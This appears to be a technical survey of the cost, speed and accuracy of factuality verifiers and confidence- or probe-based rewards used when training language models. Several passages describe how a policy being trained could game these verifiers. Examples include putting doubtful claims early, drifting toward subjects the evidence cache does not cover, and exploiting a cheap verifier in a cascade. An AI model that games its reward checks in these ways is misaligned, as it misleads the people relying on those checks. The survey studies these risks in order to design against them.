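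The next table combines the two kinds of cost. It assumes that the cluster runs for 22 hours, roughly the time needed to score the responses one at a time at 5 seconds each. This is a deliberately slow case, not Chen and colleagues' actual running time.

| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 360,640 | $0.75 per 1,000 | $270 |
| Verifier GPUs | 697 GPU-hours | $2.74 | $1,910 |
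| Training GPUs | 697 GPU-hours | $2.74 | $1,910 |
| Inference GPUs | 174 GPU-hours | $2.74 | $480 |
| Total | | | $4,570 |

Searches make up 6% of this total, but the share depends heavily on throughput. The search company charges per query, while the GPU owner charges by the hour, even when the GPUs are idle. If better scheduling cut the run to three hours, the GPU cost would fall to about $590 and searches would make up nearly a third of the bill.

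A builder can also pay a model provider to run the verifier, usually by the token. The run needs 580,160 extraction and verification calls. If each call reads 1,000 tokens of instructions, text and evidence, the total is about 580 million input tokens. The 1,000 is an assumption, and a measured figure would give a better estimate. Each dollar the provider charges per million input tokens then adds about $580 to the bill, and output tokens cost extra. The provider charges for the instructions on every call, so a long prompt with many worked examples can cost more than the evidence.

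Rajendhran and colleagues spent roughly $300 in 2025 to have GPT-4o extract and check all the claims in each response in a single call. That comes to 3 to 5 cents per response, depending on whether the $300 includes the 4,083 responses they tested with two kinds of evidence. At that rate, the example run would cost $470 to $800. However, GPT-4o did the job poorly and found no claims in about 29% of cases.

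### The price of human checking

Checking all 15,680 responses by hand would cost $62,720 at the $4 per response mentioned earlier. The searches and the verifier's GPUs together cost about $2,180 in the slow case above, or 14 cents per response. Human checking is therefore about 29 times as expensive.

The $4 estimate comes from *FActScore*, so it applies to biographies checked against Wikipedia. Checking answers on less convenient subjects against the open web would probably take longer and cost more.

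Human fact-checking would be slow even for a builder who could afford it. Online training cannot use the 128 responses from a step until it has their scores. If a team of fact-checkers took a day to score each batch, the 123 steps would take about four months.

People can still check a sample of responses. At $4 each, checking 200 would cost $800, a modest addition to the slow-case budget. The builder would learn how often the verifier is wrong about the policy's own answers, which its published accuracy doesn't measure because it was calculated on other models' texts.

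### Waiting for scores

In the simplest form of online training, writing, scoring and updating run one after another, so each step takes as long as the three stages combined.

In an invented example, writing takes 30 seconds and the update takes 20. If scoring takes another 30 seconds, close to the search limit worked out above, a step lasts 80 seconds and the training GPUs are busy for a quarter of it. If scoring takes 100 seconds, a step lasts 150 seconds and they are busy for 13% of it. Renting 32 training GPUs at $2.74 an hour each costs $88 an hour, and in the 100-second case $76 of that pays for idle time. The verifier's GPUs sit idle during writing and the update.

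The batch also isn't finished until its slowest answer is scored, so one unusually long answer, or one search that times out and has to run again, can delay the other 127. A builder can set a time limit and drop the late answers, but this removes long answers more often than short ones and so changes what the policy learns from.

Asynchronous scoring lets the stages overlap. While the pipeline scores one batch, the policy generates the next, and the training GPUs work on a batch that has already been scored. The slowest stage then sets the time per step, rather than the sum of all the stages. In the example with 30 seconds of scoring, the time per step falls from 80 seconds to 30, and the whole run from 2.7 hours to about one. Each batch can take 100 seconds to score without slowing the run, as long as the pipeline can work on several batches at once and finish one every 30 seconds. If it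 can handle only one batch at a time, each step takes 100 seconds.

Overlapping the stages means that scores arrive late. With a latency of 100 seconds and an update every 30, the policy has changed at least three times since it wrote the answers it is learning from. GRPO can correct for some of this. Its loss weights each token by the current policy's probability for that token divided by its probability under the version that wrote it, and limits this ratio's effect on the update. As the delay grows, the old answers become less like what the policy would write now, and their scores become less useful. Overlapping also leaves the number of calls unchanged, so it saves GPU-hours but not search fees.

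### Scoring once or in every run

An online run produces new answers, and each one needs its own check. If the builder changes a setting and trains again, the policy writes different answers, which all have to be scored too. Chen and colleagues compared five versions of their reward, which required scoring 78,400 responses if every version used the same number of prompts and rollouts. Saving search results helps only when a later answer leads to the same query, and two answers that state the same fact in different words may lead to different queries.

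With a fixed dataset, as in DPO, the builder scores the responses before training and can reuse the scores in any number of runs. This isn't always cheaper than scoring responses during online training. For their DPO training, Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt, about 39,200 in all, which is two and a half times as many as in one online run. They kept about 3,700 pairs, so fewer than a fifth of the scored responses went into training. By number of scores alone, the fixed dataset is cheaper only if it replaces three or more online runs.

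Online training can also need a fixed dataset. Before the online stage, Chen and colleagues trained the model on examples of careful reasoning. They sampled ten responses for each of about 3,000 other prompts and kept the one with the highest precision. This required about 30,000 scored responses, almost twice as many as the online run, which a budget for the online stage alone would leave out.

Scoring a fixed set is also easier to schedule because no training GPUs sit idle while it runs. The builder can use a slow verifier, stay within a cheap search package's rate limit and run the job overnight. If the builder stores the verdict on each claim as well as the final score, they can change the rule for choosing pairs without running more searches.

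## Cheaper verifiers that still read evidence

VeriScore makes about 60 calls per response, but many of them can run in parallel, and some are unnecessary. A builder can also merge calls, gather the evidence before training, search less often or give most of the work to a smaller model. Running calls in parallel is the natural first step because it should leave the verdicts unchanged, while the other changes all affect which errors the verifier catches.

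### Running the same calls in parallel

In Rajendhran and colleagues' timings, VeriScore's 37 model calls averaged about 2.2 seconds each, and its 23 searches about 0.9 seconds each. Extraction, search and verification have to run in order, because a search needs a claim and a verdict needs search results, but the calls within each stage are independent of each other. If all the calls in a stage ran at once, checking a response would take as long as one extraction call, one search and one verification call, or a little over 5 seconds.

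Chen and colleagues' parallel version achieves roughly that, taking just under 5 seconds per response. It uses a software library called Matrix to spread the model calls over several copies of the verifier.

The extra copies are essential to the speed because one training step of 128 responses needs 4,736 model calls, far too many for a single copy to process at once. The extra copies don't change the cost of searches and tokens.

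Chen and colleagues used the parallel version only during training and kept the original VeriScore for the final evaluation. They regard this as partial evidence that the policy had not simply adapted to one judge. But both versions use the same rules for extracting claims and search Google, so a policy that exploited either the rules or the search would score well on both.

### Merging extraction and verification

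Rajendhran and colleagues built VeriFastScore to replace the 37 model calls with one. It sends each sentence of the response to Google unchanged, which takes 14 searches instead of 23, and pools the short extracts from the results, about 186 of them or 4,000 tokens in total. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model then reads the response and the extracts together and lists the claims, marking each "Supported" or "Unsupported".

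When whole sentences serve as search queries, some contain pronouns instead of names. Rajendhran and colleagues rely on redundancy, since another sentence may name the person and bring the right page into the pool. This works only some of the time. For about 60% of claims, the claim and sentence searches had at least one page in common, and the sentence searches returned only 17% of the pages found by claim searches.

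The training data came from running VeriScore on about 9,000 responses and treating its claims and verdicts as the correct answers. The model was first trained on evidence that VeriScore had retrieved for each claim, then on a mixture that included evidence from sentence-level searches. Fine-tuning took one to two days on four A100 GPUs. The next table compares the model's output with VeriScore's. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o-mini judged whether differently worded claims matched.

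| | Correlation with VeriScore's scores | Claim found, same label | Claim found, different label | Claim missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with three worked examples | 0.33 | 19.3% | 8.2% | 71.2% |
| VeriFastScore, sentence searches | 0.80 | 66.0% | 17.6% | 15.0% |
| VeriFastScore, claim searches | 0.87 | 71.6% | 15.5% | 12.3% |

The last row shows how much better the model does with better evidence, but that setup doesn't save calls because a builder has to extract the claims before searching for them.

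A correlation r says more about a reward when converted into how often two scorers put a pair of responses in the same order. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, that share is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.80 corresponds to about 80% agreement on which of two responses is better, and 0.33 to about 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, which probably differ less in quality than responses to different prompts, so agreement within a group could be lower than 80%. Rajendhran and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 when ranking 12 models, but this matters less for training than agreement on single responses.

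The two systems gave different labels to about 21% of the claims that both found. Misreadings by the smaller model explain only part of this. When the paper's first author checked 401 claims from 21 responses against the evidence given to VeriFastScore, 8.5% of the labels were wrong. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from differences in evidence and from VeriScore's own mistakes. In one training example, the claim that the Magna Carta is officially known as the "Great Charter" has the label "Unsupported", although the pooled evidence gives that as the meaning of the Latin name. VeriScore had judged the claim using only the search results for that claim, while the training example pools the results for all claims.

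In the manual check, 76% of the errors were unsupported claims marked as supported, which favours the policy. The model missed claims in 29% of the responses, and in half of those cases (about three responses) it had listed claims only from the last few sentences. With so few cases, the pattern may be chance. If it is real, a policy could raise its score by putting doubtful statements early and safe ones at the end.

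### How much faster VeriFastScore is

The paper puts the overall speedup at 6.6 times, but the average times in its own table give a smaller figure.

| | VeriScore | VeriFastScore | Ratio of averages | Stated speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 21.4 s | 13.5 s | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Model calls | 83.0 s | 9.5 s | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Total | 104.4 s | 23.0 s | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Rajendhran and colleagues say only that they estimated the speedup from 200 responses. They may have calculated it for each response and then averaged the results, which would explain why all three stated figures are higher. Suppose two responses each take 100 seconds with the old method, and 10 and 40 seconds with the new one. The speedups are 10 and 2.5, which average 6.25, but the total time falls from 200 seconds to 50, a factor of only 4. A budget depends on total time, so 4.5 is the figure to use.

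For the example run of 15,680 responses, the search bill falls from $270 to $165. At 9.5 seconds per response, the model calls would take about 41 hours if handled one response at a time. If that time was measured on a single GPU, as the test setup suggests, the calls would cost about $113 at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, which is less than the searches.

Rajendhran and colleagues themselves doubt that VeriFastScore suits RLHF, because the model has to write out its whole list before a score is available. This delay is a serious problem when training waits for each score, but a minor one when scoring is asynchronous, since one call to an 8-billion-parameter model takes little compute.

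They also trained a version that skips the list and outputs only a score. Its accuracy was 75% on the training data, 55% on validation data and 45% on test data, and they abandoned it.

### Gathering the evidence before training

A builder can also run the searches before training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does this in Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), which passes a response only if a verifier finds no contradiction in it. The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and each comes with the reply the user received. The researchers used each reply to search Google, saved up to ten web pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three.

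For each rollout during training, a keyword search picks eight 512-token passages from the saved pages. Qwen3-32B processes the prompt, the rollout and the passages in a single call and checks for contradictions without extracting claims.

The paper reports two to four times the throughput of a VeriScore reward, depending on response length. Much of the gain probably comes from reading less text. The single call contains about 4,100 tokens of evidence, while the paper's version of VeriScore gives the verifier about 1,000 tokens for each claim, or roughly 23,600 for 23 claims. The cache also nearly eliminates search fees. At one search per prompt, the example run would need 3,920 searches instead of 360,640, and later runs could reuse the same pages.

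The weakness is that the saved pages relate to the reference reply and may not cover what the rollout says. Suppose a user asks what Marie Curie discovered, and the reference reply discusses polonium and radium, so the search returns pages on those elements. If a rollout adds that Curie taught at Oxford, the pages may not mention where she taught. In that case, the verifier finds no contradiction and passes the false statement. Because gaps in the cache can hide errors but can't create contradictions, the policy has an incentive to drift towards subjects the cache doesn't cover.

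The reference reply is also a chatbot's answer, although the paper calls it a "ground-truth response". If it is wrong or off topic, the search may return unhelpful pages. Dropping prompts with few pages removes obscure subjects, on which a model is perhaps most likely to invent things. Facts can also change after the researchers save the pages.

The paper acknowledges that the cache may be incomplete, but its developers expect relevant pages to expose most wrong answers. This is more plausible for answers with many errors. If the cache has a 40% chance of exposing each false claim, independently of the others, it catches an answer with five false claims 92% of the time but an answer with one only 40% of the time. The check would then become less reliable as the policy improves and makes fewer errors per answer.

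The builder could widen the coverage by searching with several of the policy's own answers to each prompt. Ten answers for each of the 3,920 prompts would require 39,200 searches and cost about $29. The builder could repeat this partway through training, when the policy's answers have changed.

### Searching only when the verifier is unsure

Searches for claims about the same subject often return the same pages. On one set of responses, Zheng and colleagues found that 23.5% to 66.5% of the links that earlier pipelines retrieved for a response were repeats. Their verifier, EAVer, therefore groups claims by subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs one search for the group, writes a one-sentence note on the evidence and uses that note to judge all the group's claims. Of the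 five claims that VeriScore would find in the earlier text on Marie Curie, four concern Curie and one concerns Warsaw, so EAVer would need at most about two searches.

Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer on 1,447 demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.8, which received the correct labels and had to show how to reach them through searches or common knowledge. They tested EAVer on VeriFastScore's test data and on FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

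| | Searches per response | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 19.18 | 63.4 | 55.5% | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.62 | 70.6 | 38.3% | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.14 | 73.4 | 41.6% | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 65.1 | 68.8% | 72.2 | 42.1% |

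EAVer needs about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore and has a higher macro-F1 on both sets. But it accepts more than a third of unsupported claims, and on the VeriFastScore data it accepts more of them than VeriFastScore does. As a reward, it would often let invented details pass. Further training on pairs that differed only in their verdicts reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted, from 38.5% to 34.2% in a version built on Qwen2.5-7B.

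VeriScore produced the labels for the VeriFastScore data, yet a new run of VeriScore with GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of only 63.4 against them. Changes in the model, the search results and the matching of claims could all have contributed. Agreement with these labels is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and the human-labelled results deserve more weight.

For the example run, 3.14 searches per response would cost about $37. At 100 searches per second, a step of 128 responses would need 4 seconds of searching instead of 29. But Zheng and colleagues count only searches, not model calls, and give no running times. EAVer has to pause generation for each search, so a response with three searches needs at least four rounds of generation in sequence. Its prompt also includes the approximate number of claims in the response, which a builder would not know during training.

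Verdicts reached without a search are a particular risk. EAVer was right about 85% of the claims it judged with high confidence, compared with 67% at medium confidence and 80% at low confidence. If the policy and the verifier come from the same base model, they may have learned the same false facts, and EAVer would pass those claims without looking for evidence. Removing EAVer's confidence rule raised searches on FaStFact-Bench from 4.1 to 7.65 per response. A builder worried about shared errors could accept that increase and still search about half as often as VeriFastScore.

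Wang and colleagues' OpenFC, also a trained Qwen3-8B, is much more thorough. It repeatedly chooses whether to search, open a page or give a verdict, averaging 6.72 searches and 2.35 page visits per claim. A response with 23 claims would need about 209 searches and page visits, and the searches for the example run would cost about $1,800. That is too expensive for scoring every rollout on a modest budget, but OpenFC could check a sample or handle the hardest claims.

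OpenFC's average accuracy over six fact-checking benchmarks is 70.4%, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with its own search tool. Most of that lead comes from the three benchmarks whose training data OpenFC had used. On the other three, OpenFC averages 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averages 56.1%. OpenFC is also poor at recognising missing evidence. On AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims, it correctly labelled only 11% of the "not enough information" claims. A reward that treats such claims differently from refuted ones would need a more reliable verifier.

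Published accuracy figures may not carry over to a different setup. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reported 76.4% on AVeriTeC with a 4-billion-parameter model. When Wang and colleagues ran ClaimCheck with the much stronger GPT-5.1, it scored 47.4%. The two setups differ in more than the model, so it is unclear from this comparison which figure is more representative.

### Small entailment verifiers

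Judging whether the available evidence supports a claim is a fairly narrow task, and an entailment model does only this. It takes a document and a statement and returns a probability that the document supports the statement, without writing any text. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced an entailment model with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. Its developers used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic errors, so that the model would learn to check every fact in a sentence and combine evidence from several places.

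*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared MiniCheck with larger models on about 3,000 of FActScore's human-labelled biography claims. MiniCheck was right on 83.1% of them, GPT-4o on 84.3%, and FActScore's combination of a Llama model and the word-hiding test on 73.2%. Calling every claim true would have been right on 57.4%. This is the closest a small verifier comes to matching a much larger one, although biographies checked against Wikipedia are among the easier cases.

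Replacing VeriScore's 23 verification calls with MiniCheck makes verification 400 times cheaper, but the pipeline still needs the 14 extraction calls and the searches. If each of the original model calls costs the same, the model bill falls from 37 units to 14 + 23/400, or about 14.1, a factor of 2.6. To save much more, a builder would need a cheaper way to extract claims.

Skipping extraction is a poor solution. *PremiseCheck (2026)* tested a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters on comments from peer reviews. When the model judged whole comments against the paper under review, its AUROC was 59.5. AUROC is the percentage probability that the model ranks a random faulty comment as more suspect than a random sound one, so random guessing would score 50.

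Verifiers can also do poorly on unfamiliar subjects. *FISCAL* (2025) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of financial claims and measured accuracy of 69.2% and 58.6%. Precision stayed above 85%, but recall was only 45.6% and 38.6%. If "supported" is the positive class, as is usual for such models, the model rejected more than half of the supported claims, and using it as a reward would penalise correct answers about finance. Additional training on synthetic financial examples raised accuracy to 75.6% and 62.6%, so a verifier for a specialised subject will probably need training on that subject.

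### Cascades

A cascade gives every claim to a cheap verifier and passes only the uncertain ones to an expensive one. If the cheap verifier costs c per claim, the expensive one costs s, and a share q of claims goes on to the expensive one, then

expected cost per claim = c + q · s

Suppose the cheap verifier costs $0.10 per 1,000 claims and the expensive one $9. The cascade accepts a claim if the cheap verifier's probability of support is above 90%, rejects it if the probability is below 10%, and sends the rest to the expensive verifier. If 30% of claims fall in between, the cost is $0.10 + 0.30 × $9 = $2.80 per 1,000. Verifying the example run's 360,640 claims would then cost about $1,010 instead of $3,250.

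The expensive verifier doesn't check the cheap verifier's confident verdicts, so mistakes among them go uncorrected. If the cheap verifier confidently accepts 3% of all claims by mistake, about 10,800 unsupported claims earn a reward over the run, and training makes claims of that kind more common. A builder can monitor these mistakes by sending a random 5% of the confident verdicts to the expensive verifier, which adds 0.05 × 0.70 × $9, or about $0.32 per 1,000 claims. A rising share of disagreements would suggest that the policy is exploiting the cheap verifier.

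*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) identifies two properties of a cheap verifier's probabilities that affect how many claims can safely skip a second check, calibration and sharpness. A calibrated verifier is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. A sharp one often gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. If 60% of claims are supported, a verifier that returns 60% for every claim is perfectly calibrated but useless in a cascade, because it cannot show which claims need a second check.

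A system may also have several cheap verifiers to choose from. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a method that uses two small models, priced at 10% and 20% of the final check, and learns to send easier questions to the cheaper one. If the cheaper model forwards 40% of questions to the final check, the expected cost per question is 50% of the final check's price. The more expensive model is then worth using only if it forwards fewer than 30%.

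*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) evaluated a cascade on 495 claims. The cascade pairs a small verifier that doesn't generate text with a leading language model.

| | Accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 73.83% | 14.14% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.22% | $2.92 |

The cost falls by two thirds, and any change in accuracy is within the sampling error, which is around 4 percentage points either way on 495 claims. But the cascade accepts more unsupported claims, the error that matters most in a factuality reward. Choosing which claims to pass on by confidence did no better than choosing the same number at random. The sample may be too small to show a benefit, but a builder should run the same random comparison before adopting a more elaborate rule.

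### Choosing between the verifiers

The accuracy figures in the table come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Call counts are for one response with 14 sentences and 23 claims unless otherwise noted.

| Verifier | Calls | Time | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 37 model calls, 23 searches | 100 to 120 s | F1 of 0.73 on unsupported claims, with GPT-4o | Slow, with a cost that grows with every claim |
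| Parallel VeriScore | Same as VeriScore | Under 5 s | Should match VeriScore if the models are the same | Saves no calls or search fees |
| VeriFastScore | 1 model call, 14 searches | 23 s | Correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore | Misses 15% of VeriScore's claims |
| Binary RAR's check | 1 model call, no searches during training | 2 to 4 times VeriScore's throughput | One verdict per response, so no figure per claim | Passes errors that the saved pages don't cover |
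| EAVer | Several model turns, about 3 searches | Turns run in sequence | Macro-F1 of 73 to 74 | Accepts 36% to 42% of unsupported claims |
| OpenFC | About 9 searches and page visits per claim | Steps run in sequence | 70.4% over six benchmarks | Too many calls to score every rollout |
| MiniCheck | 14 extraction calls, 23 searches, 23 very cheap checks | One short pass per claim | 83.1% on biography claims | Much weaker on unfamiliar subjects |
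| Cascade with Jev | A cheap check per claim, plus a large model for about a third | Longer for claims passed on | 74.1% on 495 claims | Accepts more unsupported claims than the large model alone |

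## Rewards read from the model's own confidence and activations

The verifiers in the last section save money by processing less evidence or processing it more efficiently. Some researchers remove evidence from the training loop altogether, relying on the idea that a language model often contains information about whether its claims are true. A model that has learned a person's birthplace tends to give the same place every time, while one that is guessing may name a different city on each attempt.

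A factuality reward can be based on the model's confidence or its activations. Confidence can mean how consistently the model repeats an answer, or the probability it gives when asked whether a claim is true. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, can use them to estimate the probability that a claim is false.

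### What the score has to get right

As in a cascade, the scores should be calibrated, so that the average score of an answer's claims estimates the answer's precision. If three claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, 2.1 of them should be true on average, which is a precision of 70%. GRPO and DPO compare answers to the same prompt, so scoring every claim too high does little harm, but scoring only certain claims too high, such as invented citations, pushes the policy towards making them.

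The score also has to remain accurate as the policy changes. If the reward is based on the policy's current confidence, training can raise it by making the model consistently repeat a wrong answer, such as a false birthplace. Scoring with a frozen copy of the starting model prevents this, because training can't change the copy's weights. But training still changes the text the copy scores, and the policy may drift towards claims that the copy scores too highly.

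Some evidence suggests that a model's activations contain information missing from its output. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 LLM judges on pairs of answers in which the better-looking one was worse. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on their activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of the probes' agreement could come from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

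These labels record human preference, not truth. The probes also had no advantage on two tasks where a judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, a setup closer to how a factuality reward works. Overall, the results make the premise plausible but don't establish it for factual claims.

### Preference pairs from confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran an early direct test in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on pairs of biographies and pairs of answers to medical questions. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people, which gives 45 pairs per person and up to 13,320 in total. In one version of the method, FactTune-FS, the preferred biography in each pair was the one with the higher FActScore. In the other, FactTune-MC, it was the one with the higher average confidence.

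GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 answered the question 20 times, and the claim's confidence score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching ones. If 15 of the 20 answers were "cello", the score was 0.75. The score measures how consistently Llama 1 answers the question. As described, the method doesn't check whether the most common answer matches the claim, so a biography's claim that Yo-Yo Ma is a flautist would also have scored 0.75.

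The table gives the average numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer. The starting models had already learned from examples to write such answers.

| Model and task | Before, correct / wrong | Pairs from FActScore | Pairs from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
| Llama 1, medical | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
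| Llama 2, medical | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

On biographies, rewarding confidence removed about as many errors as external checking, but it also removed correct claims. On medical questions it did much worse, and Llama 1 made more errors than before. One possible reason is that a question about the symptoms of a stroke has several right answers, so even a model that can produce them all would give varied replies.

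FactTune-FS had an advantage in the evaluation because it was both trained and tested with FActScore. Human raters did confirm the gain for Llama 1, judging 84.6% of the claims in its biographies correct after training, up from 58.2%. They did not rate the confidence-based version.

This method needs no searches, but it still needs computation. Sampling twenty answers for each of the 360,640 claims in the example run would take about 7.2 million short generations. A variant that used less computation resampled names in the text instead of writing questions, but it reached only 69% precision on biographies, compared with 84% for the best setup that used questions. Both models are now obsolete, but later researchers still trained without retrieval and looked for a signal that was better supervised and needed less computation.

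### A checklist and a truth score built in advance

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, which does all external checking before training. The starting model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a smaller model extracts their claims. A 72-billion-parameter verifier then compares each claim with a local copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

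The supported claims, with duplicates and unimportant claims removed, become a checklist of about 11 facts for each prompt. The supported and refuted claims together also serve as training data for a truthfulness reward model, which estimates the probability that a claim is true without using evidence. This model starts from the same pretrained weights as the policy, so it has learned the same facts and falsehoods.

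During training, another model compares each rollout with the checklist and counts the items that it states correctly (C), contradicts (X) or leaves out (M). The factual part of the reward is

¼ · C / (C + X + M) + ¼ · C / (C + X) + ½ · average truth score

If an answer states seven of 11 items correctly, contradicts one and omits three, the first two fractions are 0.64 (7 of 11) and 0.88 (7 of 8). With an average truth score of 0.80, the reward is 0.16 + 0.22 + 0.40 = 0.78. Deleting the contradictory statement raises the reward to 0.81. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise excessive length and bad formatting.

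F1@K rewards all supported claims equally, even filler. The checklist partly fixes this because only particular facts count toward coverage. But it includes only facts that appeared in at least one of the starting model's eight answers, so adding a fact missing from all eight doesn't improve coverage.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with several versions of the reward. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers to LongFact questions with the starting model's answers.

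| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall at 32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reward | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truth score only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| FActScore as the reward | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Model's own probability that a claim is true | 52.0% | 56.7% | 49.8% | 8.6% |

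Training with the truth score alone makes the model precise but much less informative. Training with the checklist alone does little for precision, although the LLM judge greatly prefers the resulting answers. Combining the two improves precision without reducing recall, and this also worked on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

These gains might be smaller with a stronger starting model. The model that scored 46.8% was a base model, trained only to predict text and given ten examples in its prompt to imitate. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version already had a FActScore of 61.1%, about the same as KLCF achieved from the base model, and KLCF raised it to 65.0%. When training started from a reasoning model, using FActScore as the reward gave higher precision than KLCF on two of the four test sets, but lower recall. The verifier that labelled the training claims also judged most of the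 final answers, so some of the improvement may reflect its mistakes.

### What preparation saves

KLCF uses no searches and about 1,450 input tokens to score a rollout, compared with 334,000 tokens for VeriScore in the same test. Scoring one training step takes 127 seconds with KLCF and 1,056 with FActScore, an 8.3-fold reduction. The paper gives this reduction as 5.4-fold, which is the figure for the whole step, from 1,141 seconds to 212.

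Preparation takes about 20 hours on four H100 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours, and would cost roughly $220 at the earlier rate of $2.74 per GPU-hour. The time saved during training makes up for those 20 hours after about 78 steps. The full run takes about 413 steps and would finish in 24 hours instead of 131, not counting preparation.

Li and colleagues say that builders can reuse the prepared material for other model sizes, but in their own experiments they built new checklists and a new truthfulness model for each size. A builder who changes the starting model would need to check whether the old material still fits.

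### Four probes in place of a verifier

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reads the reward directly from activations. The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter model, and the prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long answers. The reward scores what the policy does after a probe flags one of its claims, rather than the answers themselves.

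Two probes find likely errors. The localisation probe marks, token by token, where each claim in an answer starts and ends. The classification probe uses the activations across that span to estimate the probability that the claim is unsupported. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the policy receives the answer again in a separate context, with the claim flagged, and writes a short passage that maintains, corrects or retracts it.

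Two other probes score that passage. The correction probe estimates the probability that the passage fixes the error without adding a new one, for example by replacing a wrong date with the right one. The retraction probe estimates the probability that the passage withdraws the right part of the claim, for example by saying that the date is uncertain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training labels for all four probes. It extracted almost five million claims from 76,849 answers and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as having insufficient information. The checks found 65.5% of claims supported and 22.9% unsupported. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 514,000 corrections and 146,000 retractions. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right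 claim.

During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the text, and the probes use that copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as a product:

reward = legibility × substantiveness × probe score

The frozen Gemma also judges the first two factors, in ordinary text. A vague passage such as "some of that may be wrong" gets zero, however high its probe score. The detailed rules add a penalty of 0.2 for illegible text and keep the probe score between 0.1 and 0.95.

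Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the rules give them a smaller reward. The rules subtract an adjustable penalty λ from the retraction probe's score and multiply the result by 0.65. With a probe score of 0.9 and λ at 0.1, a retraction receives (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52, less than a correction with a score of 0.6. λ rises when retractions exceed 40% of the total. After 60 steps, before this balancing had taken effect, the policy correctly retracted half of the errors that the probes had caught but fixed under 3% of them. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

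### What makes up the 58% reduction

The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations for the trained policy together with the probes, which keep running when the system answers users. Each time the probes flag a claim, the policy writes 32 possible responses. The system chooses the most common action among them, inserts the best-scoring response of that type into the answer, and lets the policy continue from there.

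The paper's detailed results show how many errors remain at each stage, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | Errors per answer | Share of the original errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Fewer errors when corrections and retractions are in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Errors that those passages resolve, minus true claims they spoil | 7.4 | 13 points |

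Deployed without the probes, the trained model gives only the 10% reduction in hallucinations. Its answers still contain about 63 claims, so the hallucination rate falls from 27.6% to 24.9%. Even this improvement is a side effect of learning to write corrections and retractions, because the reward scores nothing else.

The 35 points come from the effect of inserted text on what the model writes next. After a passage such as "actually, let me check that", the model makes fewer unsupported claims, and slightly fewer claims overall. Without this training, the original Gemma already achieves a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and inserted passages. The trained policy achieves about 57% with one candidate passage per flagged claim, so reinforcement learning adds roughly 26 points when the probes stay in use. Choosing among 32 candidates instead of one adds very little.

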